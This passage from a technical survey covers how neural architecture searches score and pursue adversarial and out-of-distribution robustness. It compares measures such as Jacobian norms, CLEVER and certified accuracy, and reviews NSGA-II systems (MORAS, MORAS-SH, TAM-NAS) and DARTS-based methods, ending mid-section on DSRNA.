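$$\|J(x)\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{k,i} J_{k,i}(x)^2}.$$

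For a small input change $\delta$, score $k$ changes by about $\sum_i J_{k,i}\,\delta_i$, where $J$ is the Jacobian, so smaller entries mean a more stable output. The right norm depends on the attacker's budget. Score $k$ can change by up to about $\epsilon$ times the length of row $k$ under an L2 budget of $\epsilon$, and by up to about $\epsilon$ times the sum of the row's absolute values under an L-infinity budget. *DSRNA* (Hosseini, Yang and Xie, 2020) matches the norm to the budget when it uses the Jacobian as a search objective.

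Computing the full matrix takes one backward pass per class. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, reduced this to a single pass by using a random direction $v$ of length 1 in the space of the $K$ class scores:

$$\|J(x)\|_F^2 = K \; \mathbb{E}_v\big[\|v^\top J(x)\|^2\big].$$

One random direction gives a noisy estimate of the norm for a single image, but much of the noise cancels over a batch. When the norm was used as a penalty in training on handwritten digits, one direction gave nearly the same results as the exact calculation. Scoring a trained candidate with this estimate takes about as much computation as FGSM.

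The constant classifier has a Jacobian norm of zero, the best possible value. Other candidates can also get a low norm by having small class scores. Dividing every score by 100 lowers the norm by a factor of 100 but doesn't change any decisions or adversarial examples. The norm also describes only the slope at the original image.

Jung and colleagues found that the norm's ranking of the NAS-Bench-201 networks agreed well with their accuracy under FGSM. For other attacks, it agreed well at small budgets but not at larger ones, especially for APGD. *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies* (Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper, 2023) reports a similar decline from weaker to stronger attacks for measures computed on untrained networks.

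A search can also measure the loss's curvature in its most sharply curved direction, which is the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ of the curvature matrix $H$, or Hessian. Under an L2 budget of $\epsilon$, curvature adds at most about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max}\epsilon^2$ to the loss. For a CIFAR-10 image, the full matrix would have 9.4 million entries. Algorithms find $\lambda_{\max}$ without building the matrix by repeatedly computing its product with a vector, and each product takes as much computation as computing a few gradients.

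*Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) supports the measure. The paper followed a path through weight space from one trained model to another and found that $\lambda_{\max}$ rose and fell closely with the loss under attack. This shows that the measure can compare different weights in one architecture, but a search has to compare architectures. In Jung and colleagues' comparison across architectures, the measure behaved much like the Jacobian norm, with good agreement only for small budgets.

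A loss can have a low $\lambda_{\max}$ and still have a steep slope. In the earlier one-input example, the loss without curvature was the more vulnerable of the two, so $\lambda_{\max}$ ranks them in the wrong order. Extreme confidence also lowers $\lambda_{\max}$ by flattening the cross-entropy loss around the image. The constant classifier again gets a perfect score of zero.

### Bounds on the smallest successful attack

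A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change anywhere, not just at one image. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, define it as a number $K$ such that

$$\|f(u) - f(v)\| \leq K\,\|u - v\| \quad \text{for all inputs } u, v.$$

For a function with a single output, the smallest such $K$ is the largest gradient norm over all inputs. This is hard to compute for a whole network, but an upper bound is easy to calculate from the constants of its parts, without images or an attack. To get the bound, we multiply the constants of consecutive layers and add those of parallel branches whose outputs are summed.

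The resulting bound is often very loose. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 2 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the bound is 4. But together they multiply both inputs by 0.2, so the true constant is 20 times smaller. In deep networks such errors multiply, and a search that minimises the bound may reject robust candidates. Minimising the bound also favours removing operations, because "zeroize" has a constant of 0 and a cell made only of zeroize operations gets the best possible bound.

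A low constant has the same weakness as a low Jacobian norm, since small class scores can produce it. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, avoid this by comparing the constant with the margin, the lead of the predicted class $c$ over another class $j$. Let $L_j$ be the Lipschitz constant of $f_c - f_j$, using the norm that matches the attacker's budget. Then no change smaller than

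$$\beta(x) = \min_{j \neq c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_j(x)}{L_j}$$

can alter the prediction. With a margin of 3 and a constant of 6, for example, the attacker needs a change of at least 0.5. Dividing all the scores by 100 changes both numbers equally and leaves $\beta$ as it was.

Weng and colleagues built the CLEVER score on this result, replacing $L_j$ with an estimate for the neighbourhood of one image. The algorithm draws 500 batches of 1,024 random points within a radius $R$ of the image, computes the gradient norm of the margin at each point, and keeps the largest value from each batch. It then fits a distribution with a finite upper limit to these 500 maxima and uses that limit as the estimate. The score cannot exceed $R$, because the estimate may not hold beyond that radius.

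These settings require 512,000 gradients per image and wrong class, or about 4.6 million per CIFAR-10 image for all nine wrong classes. A 40-step PGD attack needs 40 per image. CLEVER therefore requires far too much computation to score thousands of candidates unless a search uses many fewer samples, which makes the estimate less reliable.

CLEVER also gives no guarantee. On up to a quarter of the test images for Inception-v3, a large image classifier, the score was higher than the size of an adversarial perturbation that an attack had already found. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes a more drastic failure. A step function is placed in front of a fragile network and rounds every colour value to one of the 256 levels that ordinary images already use. The network's predictions on ordinary images stay the same, but its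 gradient becomes zero almost everywhere, so all the sampled gradients are zero and the fragile network gets the maximum score.

In a reply, *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) handle such cases by replacing the step function with a differentiable approximation when they compute gradients. That works if someone knows which part of the network masks the gradient, but in a search nobody inspects each candidate to find out.

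Certified bounds do give a guarantee. A verifier calculates limits on every intermediate value that hold for all inputs within the budget, and passes these limits from layer to layer. If the correct class has the highest score even in the worst case, no attack within that budget can succeed. *SoK* (2020), a survey of such methods, describes the result as a lower bound on robust accuracy against any attack, under stated conditions. The share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified is the certified accuracy, so

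$$\text{certified accuracy} \leq \text{true robust accuracy} \leq \text{accuracy under a given attack}.$$

If a model has 30% certified accuracy and 45% accuracy under AutoAttack, its true robust accuracy lies between the two. Certified accuracy cannot overstate robustness to the stated perturbation budget but can greatly understate it, because the bounds used to certify a network usually become looser with every layer. A search may therefore choose networks that are easy to verify over more robust ones. Hosseini and colleagues used certified bounds as a search objective, but found the bounds' gradients slow to compute in large search spaces and developed the Jacobian measure as a faster alternative.

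A certificate guarantees only that a prediction will not change within a given radius, so a wrong prediction can also be certified. With ten equally common classes, a constant classifier, which gives every image the same label, is wrong on 90% of images. Its margin is positive and its Lipschitz constant is zero, so its certified radius is unlimited for every image, and a search that maximised the average radius would choose it. Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, so on that measure the constant classifier scores 10%.

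### Measures for shifted data

The usual test of OOD generalisation is accuracy on corrupted images. CIFAR-10-C applies 15 corruptions, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. Each of the 75 resulting test sets has 10,000 images, so evaluating a candidate takes 750,000 predictions but no gradients. Jung and colleagues found that the rankings of NAS-Bench-201 networks under different corruptions were mostly unrelated, so a network with a good average can still do very badly on some corruptions. A candidate can also do well because its training data contained similar corruptions, in which case its score is weak evidence of how it will handle new ones.

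Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich, who created these test sets, also proposed the mean corruption error. It compares the model's error rate $E_{s,c}$ at severity $s$ of corruption $c$ with that of a fixed baseline network, and averages over the corruptions:

$$\text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} \frac{\sum_{s} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s} E^{\text{base}}_{s,c}}.$$

Suppose a model has 40% error on noise and 30% on blur, and the baseline has 80% and 40%. The ratios of the model's error to the baseline's are 50% and 75%, so the mean score is 62.5%. Cutting the blur error by ten points would lower its ratio by 25 points, but the same cut for noise would lower its ratio by only 12.5. The same reduction in error therefore improves the score more where the baseline's error was lower.

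A variant, the relative mean corruption error, first subtracts the error rate on clean images from the error rate on each type of corruption. The constant classifier is wrong 90% of the time on both clean and corrupted images, so it gets a perfect relative error of zero.

Accuracy on unseen domains covers larger shifts, such as from photographs to drawings. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ho, Vo and colleagues, 2025) measures it with several test sets, including sketches and stylised images, and finds that ordinary accuracy does not predict it very well. The measure takes little compute, but once a search has used a domain to compare candidates, that domain is no longer unseen, and testing the winner on it again gives too favourable a result.

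The OOD detection measure described earlier, which compares the warning scores of random unfamiliar and familiar inputs, is called AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). An alternative, AUPR (area under the precision-recall curve), depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, unlike AUROC. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the unfamiliar inputs and 10% of the familiar ones. With 1,000 of each, 90% of its warnings are correct. With 1,000 unfamiliar and 9,000 familiar inputs, it gives 900 correct and 900 false warnings, so half are correct. AUROC is the same in both cases, but AUPR is lower in the second. Two AUPR values are therefore comparable only if the test sets have the same proportion of unfamiliar inputs.

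The constant classifier is equally confident about every input, so it detects unfamiliar inputs no better than chance, with an AUROC of 50%. But a network can score well for a trivial reason. If its confidence drops for images without colour, it will separate handwritten digits from CIFAR-10 photographs almost perfectly and may still fail on colour photographs of unfamiliar objects.

### The measures compared

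The fourth column gives the constant classifier's result on ten balanced classes. Costs are per candidate, after training.

| Measure | What it captures | Cost | Constant classifier | Other ways to score well without being robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional robust accuracy | Correct answers that survive an attack | 1 gradient per image for FGSM, often 10 to 100 for PGD | 100% (perfect) | Low clean accuracy, weak attack, gradient masking |
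| Overall robust accuracy | Correct answers under attack, among all images | Same | 10% | Weak attack, gradient masking |
| Accuracy on pre-generated examples | Resistance to another model's adversarial examples | 1 prediction per image | About 10% | Making different mistakes from the attacked model |
| Harmonic robustness score | Balance of clean and robust accuracy | Same as the attack | 10%, or 18.2% with conditional accuracy | Weak attack, gradient masking |
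| Jacobian norm | Slope of the class scores | About 1 gradient per image | 0 (perfect) | Small class scores, vulnerability to larger changes |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Sharpest curvature of the loss | Several gradients per image | 0 (perfect) | Steep slope, extreme confidence |
| Lipschitz bound | Greatest possible sensitivity | No images needed | 0 (perfect) | Small class scores |
| CLEVER | Estimated size of the smallest successful attack | 512,000 gradients per image and wrong class | $R$ (perfect) | Gradient masking |
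| Certified accuracy | Correct answers that no attack within the budget can change | Depends on the verifier, high for large networks | 10% | None within the stated budget |
| Accuracy on corrupted images | OOD generalisation to noise, blur and similar changes | 750,000 predictions on CIFAR-10-C | 10% | Training on similar corruptions |
| Mean corruption error | The same, relative to a baseline | Same | Poor, but perfect in the relative version | Gains mainly where the baseline is already good |
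| Accuracy on unseen domains | OOD generalisation to new kinds of images | 1 prediction per image | 10% | Domain already used in training or search |
| AUROC or AUPR | OOD detection | 1 prediction per image | Chance | Unfamiliar inputs that differ in an obvious way |

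## How does an evolutionary search trade accuracy against robustness?

An evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates and repeatedly replaces the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger ones. A single score makes it obvious which candidates are stronger, but when clean and robust accuracy are separate objectives, the search needs a way to compare a candidate with higher clean accuracy to one with higher robust accuracy. It should also preserve a range of trade-offs instead of many near-copies of one. NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm from 2002, does both.

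### One generation of NSGA-II

NSGA-II needs every candidate written as a list of numbers. A NAS-Bench-201 cell can be written as six numbers from 0 to 4, one for the operation on each edge. Crossover combines two parents. For example, the first half of 3-3-1-0-2-3 and the second half of 1-3-4-3-3-0 give the child 3-3-1-3-3-0. Mutation then changes an entry at random, perhaps to 3-3-1-3-2-0. The child shares most of its design with its parents, but the search still has to measure its accuracy and robustness.

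Suppose the search has scored these five candidates (a new invented set, in percent):

| Candidate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Front |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 45 | 1 |
| B | 83 | 50 | 1 |
| C | 80 | 52 | 1 |
| D | 82 | 48 | 2 |
| E | 79 | 44 | 3 |

Non-dominated sorting divides the candidates into fronts. The first front is the Pareto front of the whole group, here A, B and C. The algorithm sets these aside and finds the Pareto front of the rest. D is better than E on both objectives, so D forms the second front and E the third. A and D have the same average, 65%, but they are in different fronts because B is better than D on both objectives, while no candidate is better than A on both.

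Within a front, NSGA-II prefers candidates in sparsely populated regions. It sorts the front by each objective $m$ and computes the crowding distance of candidate $i$ from its neighbours $i^+$ and $i^-$ on either side:

$$\text{crowding}(i) = \sum_m \frac{f_m(i^+) - f_m(i^-)}{f_m^{\max} - f_m^{\min}}.$$

The candidates at the two ends get an infinite crowding distance, so the search keeps them. Suppose crossover produces F, with 84% clean and 47% robust accuracy. No candidate dominates F, so it joins the first front between A and B. Its crowding distance is 2/5 + 5/7 = 1.11. B now lies between F and C, and its crowding distance is 4/5 + 5/7 = 1.51.

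The algorithm pools parents and children and fills the next population front by front. If there is room for only three of the six candidates, the first front has one member too many. A and C stay because they are the extremes, and B stays because it is less crowded than F, so F drops out. The algorithm chooses parents for the next generation through small tournaments. In each one, it draws a few candidates at random and picks the one in the best front, or the least crowded one if several share that front.

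Researchers often track progress with the hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area that the front dominates above a reference point. With the reference at 75% clean and 40% robust accuracy, A contributes 10 × 5 = 50, B adds 8 × 5 = 40 and C adds 5 × 2 = 10, for a total of 100. Including F would raise the total only to 102.

Since parents compete with their children, the search never loses a good candidate to chance. When scores are noisy, it also keeps mediocre candidates that scored well by luck, unless it measures them again. The hypervolume can therefore rise even when the candidates are not improving.

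### Three systems from 2021 to 2023

Early evolutionary searches for robust architectures avoided much of the computation that attacks require. RAS, for example, scored candidates by their accuracy on clean images and on 2,812 stored adversarial examples. Later systems attacked the candidates directly and used NSGA-II to handle the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. MORAS, from Liu and Jin's *Multi-objective Search of Robust Neural Architectures against Multiple Types of Adversarial Attacks* (2021), trains every candidate. MORAS-SH, from Liu, Cheng and Jin's *Bi-fidelity Evolutionary Multiobjective Search for Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Architectures* (2022), replaces that training with a supernet. TAM-NAS, from Xie, Wang and colleagues' *Tiny Adversarial Multi-Objective Oneshot Neural Architecture Search* (2021), also uses a supernet, and searches for very small networks.

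| | MORAS | MORAS-SH | TAM-NAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Clean error, error under one of five attacks | Clean error, FGSM error, a predicted score | Clean accuracy, PGD accuracy, number of parameters |
| Search space | Two kinds of cell, eight operations | Four blocks of 14 edges, four operations | 16 layers, each with 22 possible blocks and ten widths |
| Adversarial training during the search | 15 rounds per candidate on 10,000 images | 400 rounds for the supernet, with seven-step PGD | 1,000 rounds for the supernet, with a faster approximation of PGD |
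| Search cost | 1,500 short training runs | About two days for the supernet, three for the search | About 42 GPU hours for the supernet, then some 1,000 candidates to test |
| Final clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 82.8% | 85.1–86.0% | 79.9% |
| Final accuracy under PGD at 8/255 | 58.4% (50 steps) | 51.6–52.7% (100 steps) | 31.1% (100 steps) |

The final figures do not rank the three searches, because the networks differ in size and each group trained its winners differently.

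The systems also differ in how they create children. MORAS and MORAS-SH use operators designed for continuous quantities, which place a child's numbers near those of its parents. This treats the operation codes as points on a scale, though operation 3 is not usefully halfway between operations 2 and 4. TAM-NAS instead copies whole blocks and widths from either parent.

### MORAS and the luck of the draw

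Liu and Jin wanted networks that resist several kinds of attack, because a defender cannot know which one an attacker will use. Making each attack a separate objective would complicate the search, and running all of them on every candidate would take too long. MORAS therefore picks one of five attacks at random for each candidate. Four use the candidate's own gradients: FGSM, FGSM from a random starting point, seven-step PGD, and BIM, which is essentially PGD without the random start. The fifth uses FGSM examples created against another network, VGG-19.

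Some attacks are stronger than others, so raw error rates would reward candidates that drew a weak one. Before the search, Liu and Jin measured 18 hand-designed networks under each attack $i$ and recorded the mean error $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The second objective is

$$f_2 = \frac{\text{Err} - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Suppose the hand-designed networks average 64% error under PGD and 58% under FGSM, with a standard deviation of four points for each attack. A candidate with 60% error under PGD scores −1 because its error is one standard deviation below the average. It counts as more robust than a candidate with 58% error under FGSM, which scores 0.

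This corrects for the average strength of each attack, but a candidate that does well against FGSM and poorly against PGD still benefits if FGSM is drawn for it. The published algorithm scores only new candidates, so a survivor keeps its first score. Liu and Jin point out that a line of descendants will face various attacks over the generations. This reduces the problem for designs that keep reproducing but does not correct any individual score.

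The search takes a lot of computation even with one attack per candidate. It trains 30 candidates in each of 50 generations, for a total of 1,500 training runs. Each run uses one-step adversarial training, which takes little computation, but together the runs process as many images as 4,500 passes over the full CIFAR-10 training set. Liu and Jin's final training took only 30 passes, so the search processed as many images as training 150 final networks would.

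The search on CIFAR-10 ended with four networks on the Pareto front. After full training, the two that the search had rated most robust were the least robust under PGD, and only two of the four remained on the front for clean and PGD accuracy. A separate search on CIFAR-100 also produced four networks, and the one it had rated least robust turned out to have the highest clean and PGD accuracy.

Liu and Jin also ran a search for clean accuracy alone. After the same 30 rounds of training, the best network from that search had 83.58% clean accuracy and 36.97% accuracy under seven-step PGD, while the best MORAS network had 84.10% and 39.71%. The gain in robustness is modest, and the gain in clean accuracy is odd, because searching for clean accuracy alone should produce the higher score on that measure. This suggests that differences of about half a point reflect noise in the searches or the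 training, but Liu and Jin report no repeated runs to test this.

Two of the attacks gave implausible results. BIM left the best MORAS network with 74.40% accuracy, although single-step FGSM with the same budget cut it to 42.55%. A faulty BIM setup seems a more likely explanation than gradient masking, because PGD, which is nearly the same attack, worked normally. If the search had the same fault, about a fifth of its candidates faced an attack so weak that their robustness score measured little beyond clean accuracy. The examples made against VGG-19 cut accuracy to 45.02% with less than a quarter of the budget. It is surprising that examples designed to fool a different network did nearly as much damage as the direct attack.

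For the main comparison, Liu and Jin trained their most robust architecture for 200 rounds with an improved method. Its accuracy under seven-step PGD rose from 39.71% to 58.56%. That gain was about seven times the 2.7 points that MORAS had gained over the accuracy-only search. Under 50-step PGD, accuracy was 58.41%, ten points above a version of ResNet-18 trained the same way. However, the architecture's accuracy under FGSM was one point higher than under 50-step PGD, while the gap for ResNet-18 was seven points. The small gap could come from an unusually smooth loss or from gradient masking. Liu and Jin did not run AutoAttack, which might have distinguished the two.

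### MORAS-SH and its two levels of measurement

MORAS-SH searches a space of $4^{56}$ (about $5 \times 10^{33}$) architectures. Candidates take their weights from a supernet trained with seven-step PGD. Attacking thousands of candidates still takes time, so Liu and colleagues evaluate them at two levels of fidelity.

The low-fidelity measurement uses 2,000 of the 10,000 validation images and provides the first two objectives, clean error and adversarial error. The high-fidelity measurement uses all 10,000. Both use inherited weights and replace seven-step PGD with FGSM, which is about eight times faster. The high-fidelity measurement therefore reduces sampling error, but not the errors that come from shared weights or a weak attack. For an accuracy of 55%, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points on 2,000 images and 0.5 on 10,000.

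The search makes few high-fidelity measurements and uses them to train a surrogate, a small model that predicts a candidate's score from its architecture. The search starts with 200 measured architectures. Every 20 generations, it measures ten more from the current population, chosen because they look promising or because the surrogate's predictions for them are uncertain, and retrains the surrogate. The surrogate predicts the average of clean and adversarial error, and the search uses this prediction as its third objective.

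In the five-candidate example, B dominates D. Suppose the surrogate predicts an average error of 33% for D and 34% for B. D is then better than B on one of three objectives and moves into the first front. A candidate that scored poorly in the low-fidelity test by chance can therefore remain in consideration. The drawback is a larger front, because D also stays in it when the surrogate's prediction is wrong.

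Liu and colleagues tested two kinds of surrogate, which produced fronts of 91 and 43 networks. High-fidelity measurements of clean and adversarial error reduced each front to eight. Some networks dropped out because this second round had only two objectives, but a search without a surrogate had two objectives from the start, and its front still shrank from 13 networks to four. A search that used only high-fidelity measurements completed too few generations in three days to find good architectures.

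All 16 remaining networks then received 110 rounds of adversarial training from scratch. Their average accuracy was 85.5% on clean images and 52.1% under 100-step PGD, compared with 85.0% and 52.0% for the four networks found without the surrogate. The surrogate improved clean accuracy slightly and robustness hardly at all. ResNet-18 reached 83.9% and 51.5%. A competing search method, MSRobNet, found a network with 84.8% and 52.9%, but it needed eight supernets. At the speed Liu and colleagues report, training them would take about 16 days instead of two.

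The architectures did not transfer consistently to other data. After training on CIFAR-100, five of the six that Liu and colleagues tested were less robust than ResNet-18 under 100-step PGD. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, robust accuracy ranged from 52.8% to 66.3%, though the six had been within about a percentage point of each other on CIFAR-10. The best SVHN result is probably too high, because that network's accuracy was still falling as the attack got longer, from 85.7% with seven steps to 73.7% with 20 and 66.3% with 100.

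### TAM-NAS and model size

TAM-NAS adds the number of parameters as a third objective, for networks that have to run on phones. Unlike robustness, size can be computed exactly and almost instantly. A small network can stay on the Pareto front even if a larger one is better on both accuracies, so one search can serve several devices. Guo and colleagues had instead searched separately for small, medium and large RobNet networks.

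The search space is built on ShuffleNetV2, a compact hand-designed network. Some of its 22 blocks are ordinary compact ones, and others compare each part of the image with every other part, which Xie and colleagues expected to filter out adversarial noise. Training the supernet takes 1,000 rounds of 2.5 minutes each on one GPU. It trains 50 randomly sampled architectures one after another, for 20 rounds each. With 22 blocks to choose from, a given block appears in a given layer in only about two of those architectures on average, so the weights that candidates inherit from the supernet are a rough basis for comparing them.

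Xie, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared fine-tuning the inherited weights with training from scratch for networks on the Pareto front, in the journal version of their paper, *Tiny adversarial multi-objective one-shot neural architecture search*. Compared with fine-tuning, training from scratch raised clean accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points on average and accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255 by 5 to 9 points, depending on how they had trained the supernet. It also changed the networks' ranking considerably. In one search, the network with the highest clean and adversarial accuracy after training from scratch had not looked best beforehand.

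The most robust network on the front after this training had 2.19 million parameters, 79.87% clean accuracy and 31.09% accuracy under 100-step PGD. Xie and colleagues then built another by hand, using the most common block and width for each layer among the ten best searched networks. It had 2.15 million parameters, 80.50% clean accuracy and 34.41% robust accuracy. It beat the searched network on all three objectives, so the search had missed at least one better network in its own space. The ranking of individual networks was not informative, but the most common choices among them were. These were wide layers and noise-filtering blocks near the input, and narrow, ordinary blocks later.

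The hand-assembled network's small size greatly reduced its robustness. RobNet-small, with about twice as many parameters, kept 48.07% accuracy under the same attack, and Xie and colleagues concede that their network cannot compete with it. They argue that 8/255 is an unrealistically large attack budget. At 2/255, their network reached 70.66% accuracy, compared with 69.12% for a ResNet-18 five times its size. The journal version lists MORAS's CIFAR-100 results in a CIFAR-10 table, which makes MORAS look more than 20 points less accurate than it was.

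### Evolutionary work since then

More recent searches extend the approach to other kinds of networks and threats. Dong and colleagues list a 2023 search, G-RNA, for networks that process graphs, such as papers linked by citations. An attacker on a graph can add or remove links instead of changing colour values, so the perturbation budget counts edits. A 2024 search covers hybrid architectures, which combine different building blocks in one network. *Defending against backdoor attacks via module switching* (2026) evolves combinations of modules from already trained models to disrupt backdoors while preserving ordinary performance.

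Other work changes how the search scores candidates. NERO-Net (2026) leaves adversarial training out of the evolutionary loop, and TRNAS scores candidates without training them. Evolution can also adjust training settings or the components of language-model agents.

It is hard to tell how much any of these changes helps, because the searches use different budgets. For example, MORAS stopped after 50 generations and MORAS-SH after three days. Dong and colleagues call for benchmarks that give every method the same evaluation budget and report robustness, ordinary performance and how much computation the search used.

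### Choosing one model from the front

NSGA-II returns a set of models, but most users need only one. In the five-candidate example, moving from A to B lowers clean accuracy by two points and raises robust accuracy by five. Moving from B to C lowers clean accuracy by three points and raises robust accuracy by only two. B is therefore a natural compromise for someone who values a point of clean accuracy as much as a point of robust accuracy. A user who expects frequent attacks may still prefer C.

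Measurement error complicates the choice. D is one point behind B in clean accuracy and two points behind in robust accuracy, but each figure has a standard error of about one point, so a second measurement could easily put D on the front. Sampling error matters less when two candidates are tested on the same images, but shared weights and short training add other errors. Choosing one network by its search scores and discarding the rest is therefore risky, as the reversals in MORAS and TAM-NAS show.

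It is safer to train every network on the front fully before choosing, though this takes more compute. For MORAS-SH, Liu and colleagues ran full adversarial training on all 16 networks, then picked three for each surrogate according to their trade-offs. The choice made little difference on CIFAR-10, because all 16 were within 0.9 points of each other in clean accuracy and 1.1 points under 100-step PGD. Where the differences are larger, the final choice needs separate validation images and a stronger attack than the search used.

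Keeping several models is another option. Dong and colleagues suggest evolving complementary defences for different threats, then combining them by voting or selecting one to suit the situation. This takes more computation per prediction, and it helps only if the models fail on different inputs. Models on a Pareto front may not, because NSGA-II spreads candidates out by their scores, and two networks with different scores can still be fooled by the same images. Pang and colleagues found this overlap among searched models, so a search meant to produce an ensemble would have to measure shared failures directly.

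## How does gradient-based search include robustness?

A gradient-based search blends all candidate architectures into one network and uses gradients to decide which parts to strengthen, whereas an evolutionary search scores candidates one by one. Most gradient-based searches for robust architectures extend DARTS (differentiable architecture search), which Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018) designed for accuracy alone. The extensions differ mainly in where they add robustness to the calculation.

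### How DARTS works

A DARTS cell has two inputs, which are the outputs of the previous two cells, and four intermediate nodes. Each intermediate node receives an edge from both inputs and from every earlier intermediate node, which makes 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14 edges. An edge has eight possible operations: four kinds of convolution, two kinds of pooling, a skip connection and "zeroize". During the search, every edge applies all eight at once and adds up the results:

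$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o} p_o\, o(x), \qquad p_o = \frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o'} \exp(\alpha_{o'})}.$$

The architecture weights $\alpha$ start at zero, so each of the eight operations contributes one eighth of the result. If one weight rises to 2 and the others stay at zero, that operation's share grows to 51% and each of the other seven falls to 7%. Gradient descent adjusts these weights because it cannot choose directly from a list of operations.

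DARTS looks for the $\alpha$ with the lowest validation loss, given weights $w$ that minimise the training loss. Training the weights to completion after every change in $\alpha$ would take too long, so the search alternates between small steps. One step changes $\alpha$ to lower the validation loss, and the next changes $w$ to lower the training loss. The step for $\alpha$ follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\alpha L_{\text{val}}\big(w - \xi\, \nabla_w L_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha),\; \alpha\big).$$

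The first argument is what the weights would become after one more training step of size $\xi$. This look-ahead lets the gradient reflect how the weights will respond to a new architecture. Setting $\xi = 0$ removes the look-ahead and saves time.

A small example from Liu and colleagues illustrates the difference. It has one weight $w$ and one architecture weight $\alpha$, with $L_{\text{train}} = (w - \alpha)^2$ and $L_{\text{val}} = \alpha w - 2\alpha + 1$. Training always moves $w$ to $\alpha$, so the validation loss after training is $(\alpha - 1)^2$, and the best choice is $\alpha = 1$. With $\xi = 0$, the search treats $w$ as fixed and computes a slope of $w - 2$. It keeps raising $\alpha$ until $w$ and $\alpha$ both equal 2, where the validation loss is 1 instead of 0. With $\xi = 0.5$, the look-ahead step sets $w = \alpha$, and the search computes the correct slope, $2\alpha - 2$.

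On CIFAR-10, DARTS found a cell with 2.76% test error using the look-ahead and 3.00% without it, while random search in the same space reached 3.29%. Four repeated searches took 4 GPU days with the look-ahead and 1.5 without it. When Liu and colleagues alternated the same updates but used all the data for both the weights and the architecture parameters, instead of holding out separate validation data, the error rose to 4.16%, worse than random search.

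After the search, DARTS keeps the two strongest operations other than zeroize entering each intermediate node, each from a different earlier node. It then discards the supernet's weights, stacks copies of the cell into a larger network and trains that network from scratch.

### Three places for a robustness term

A general form of the problem has room for robustness in three places:

$$\min_\alpha\; L_{\text{val}}(w^*(\alpha), \alpha) + \gamma R(w^*(\alpha), \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_w L^{\text{adv}}_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha), \quad c(\alpha) \leq 0.$$

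A search can train the network's weights on adversarial examples, which changes the inner loss $L^{\text{adv}}_{\text{train}}$. It can add to the outer loss a term $R$ that grows when the network is fragile. Or it can restrict the architecture weights directly through a condition $c$, which it usually enforces with a penalty.

Changing only the inner loss affects the architecture indirectly, because the gradient for $\alpha$ still comes from clean validation images. The search therefore favors architectures that stay accurate on clean images when their weights are trained adversarially, and these may not be the most robust ones.

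### Adversarial training of the supernet

RobNet, the 2019 study by Guo and colleagues, came before the robust versions of DARTS. It used gradients to train a supernet but chose architectures by sampling. The search space had 14 edges, each of which could carry a convolution, a skip connection, both or neither, giving $4^{14}$, or about 270 million, possible cells. For every batch of images, the algorithm switched off a random set of operations, used seven-step PGD to generate adversarial examples against the remaining subnetwork, and trained that subnetwork on them.

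Fine-tuning the 1,000 sampled architectures for three rounds raised their robust accuracy considerably, because the shared weights had been a compromise among all the candidates. Robust accuracy also rose strongly with an architecture's density, the share of possible connections it uses.

A second search let every cell have its own design, which made the space far too large to sample without a filter. For each cell, Guo and colleagues computed a matrix that measures how strongly input and output channels are active in the same places, once for clean images and once for adversarial ones. In 50 sampled networks, those with a larger difference between the two matrices in the deeper cells tended to have a larger gap between clean and robust accuracy. The search therefore rejected candidates with large differences before fine-tuning. The resulting network, RobNet-free, had 82.79% clean accuracy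 and 52.57% accuracy under 100-step PGD with 5.5 million parameters. RobNet-large, which repeats one cell design, had 78.57% and 49.24% with 6.9 million. Enlarging RobNet-large to 33.4 million parameters raised clean accuracy by seven points but robust accuracy by only one.

*Effective, Efficient and Robust Neural Architecture Search* (Yue, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduces E2RNAS, which is built on DARTS. E2RNAS also puts adversarial examples only in the inner loss, and it makes them with a one-step attack at a budget of 2/255. The outer problem has two objectives, clean validation loss and the number of parameters.

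Yue and colleagues gave the final networks standard training, so the robust accuracies are low. Their largest network had 96.36% clean accuracy and 10.21% under ten-step PGD at 2/255, compared with 97.35% and 9.53% for PC-DARTS, which searches for accuracy alone. The search took 0.84 GPU days, about twice as long as PC-DARTS. The attack was poorly tuned because its step size was 2.5 times the budget, so every step moved each colour value to one edge of the allowed range. Smaller steps might have lowered all the robust accuracies.

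The effect of the adversarial examples is clearest in a test on networks of about 2.1 million parameters. The search with adversarial examples found a network with 95.81% clean accuracy and 9.61% robust accuracy, while the search without them found one with 97.16% and 8.91%. The adversarial inner loss raised robust accuracy by 0.7 points and lowered clean accuracy by about twice as much.

### Robustness terms in the outer loss

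DSRNA, by Hosseini and colleagues, adds a robustness measure to the outer loss and leaves the inner loss as standard training:

$$\min_\alpha \sum_{i} L(w^*(\alpha), \alpha, x_i) - \gamma R(w^*(\alpha), \alpha, x_i).$$

Here $R$ is higher for more robust networks, so the search subtracts it. One version uses a certified bound. For each operation, the algorithm calculates linear functions that enclose the output from above and below, multiplies them by the operation's architecture weight, and passes them on to the next node. The bound for the whole network is then a function of $\alpha$ with a gradient of its own. The other version uses the Jacobian:

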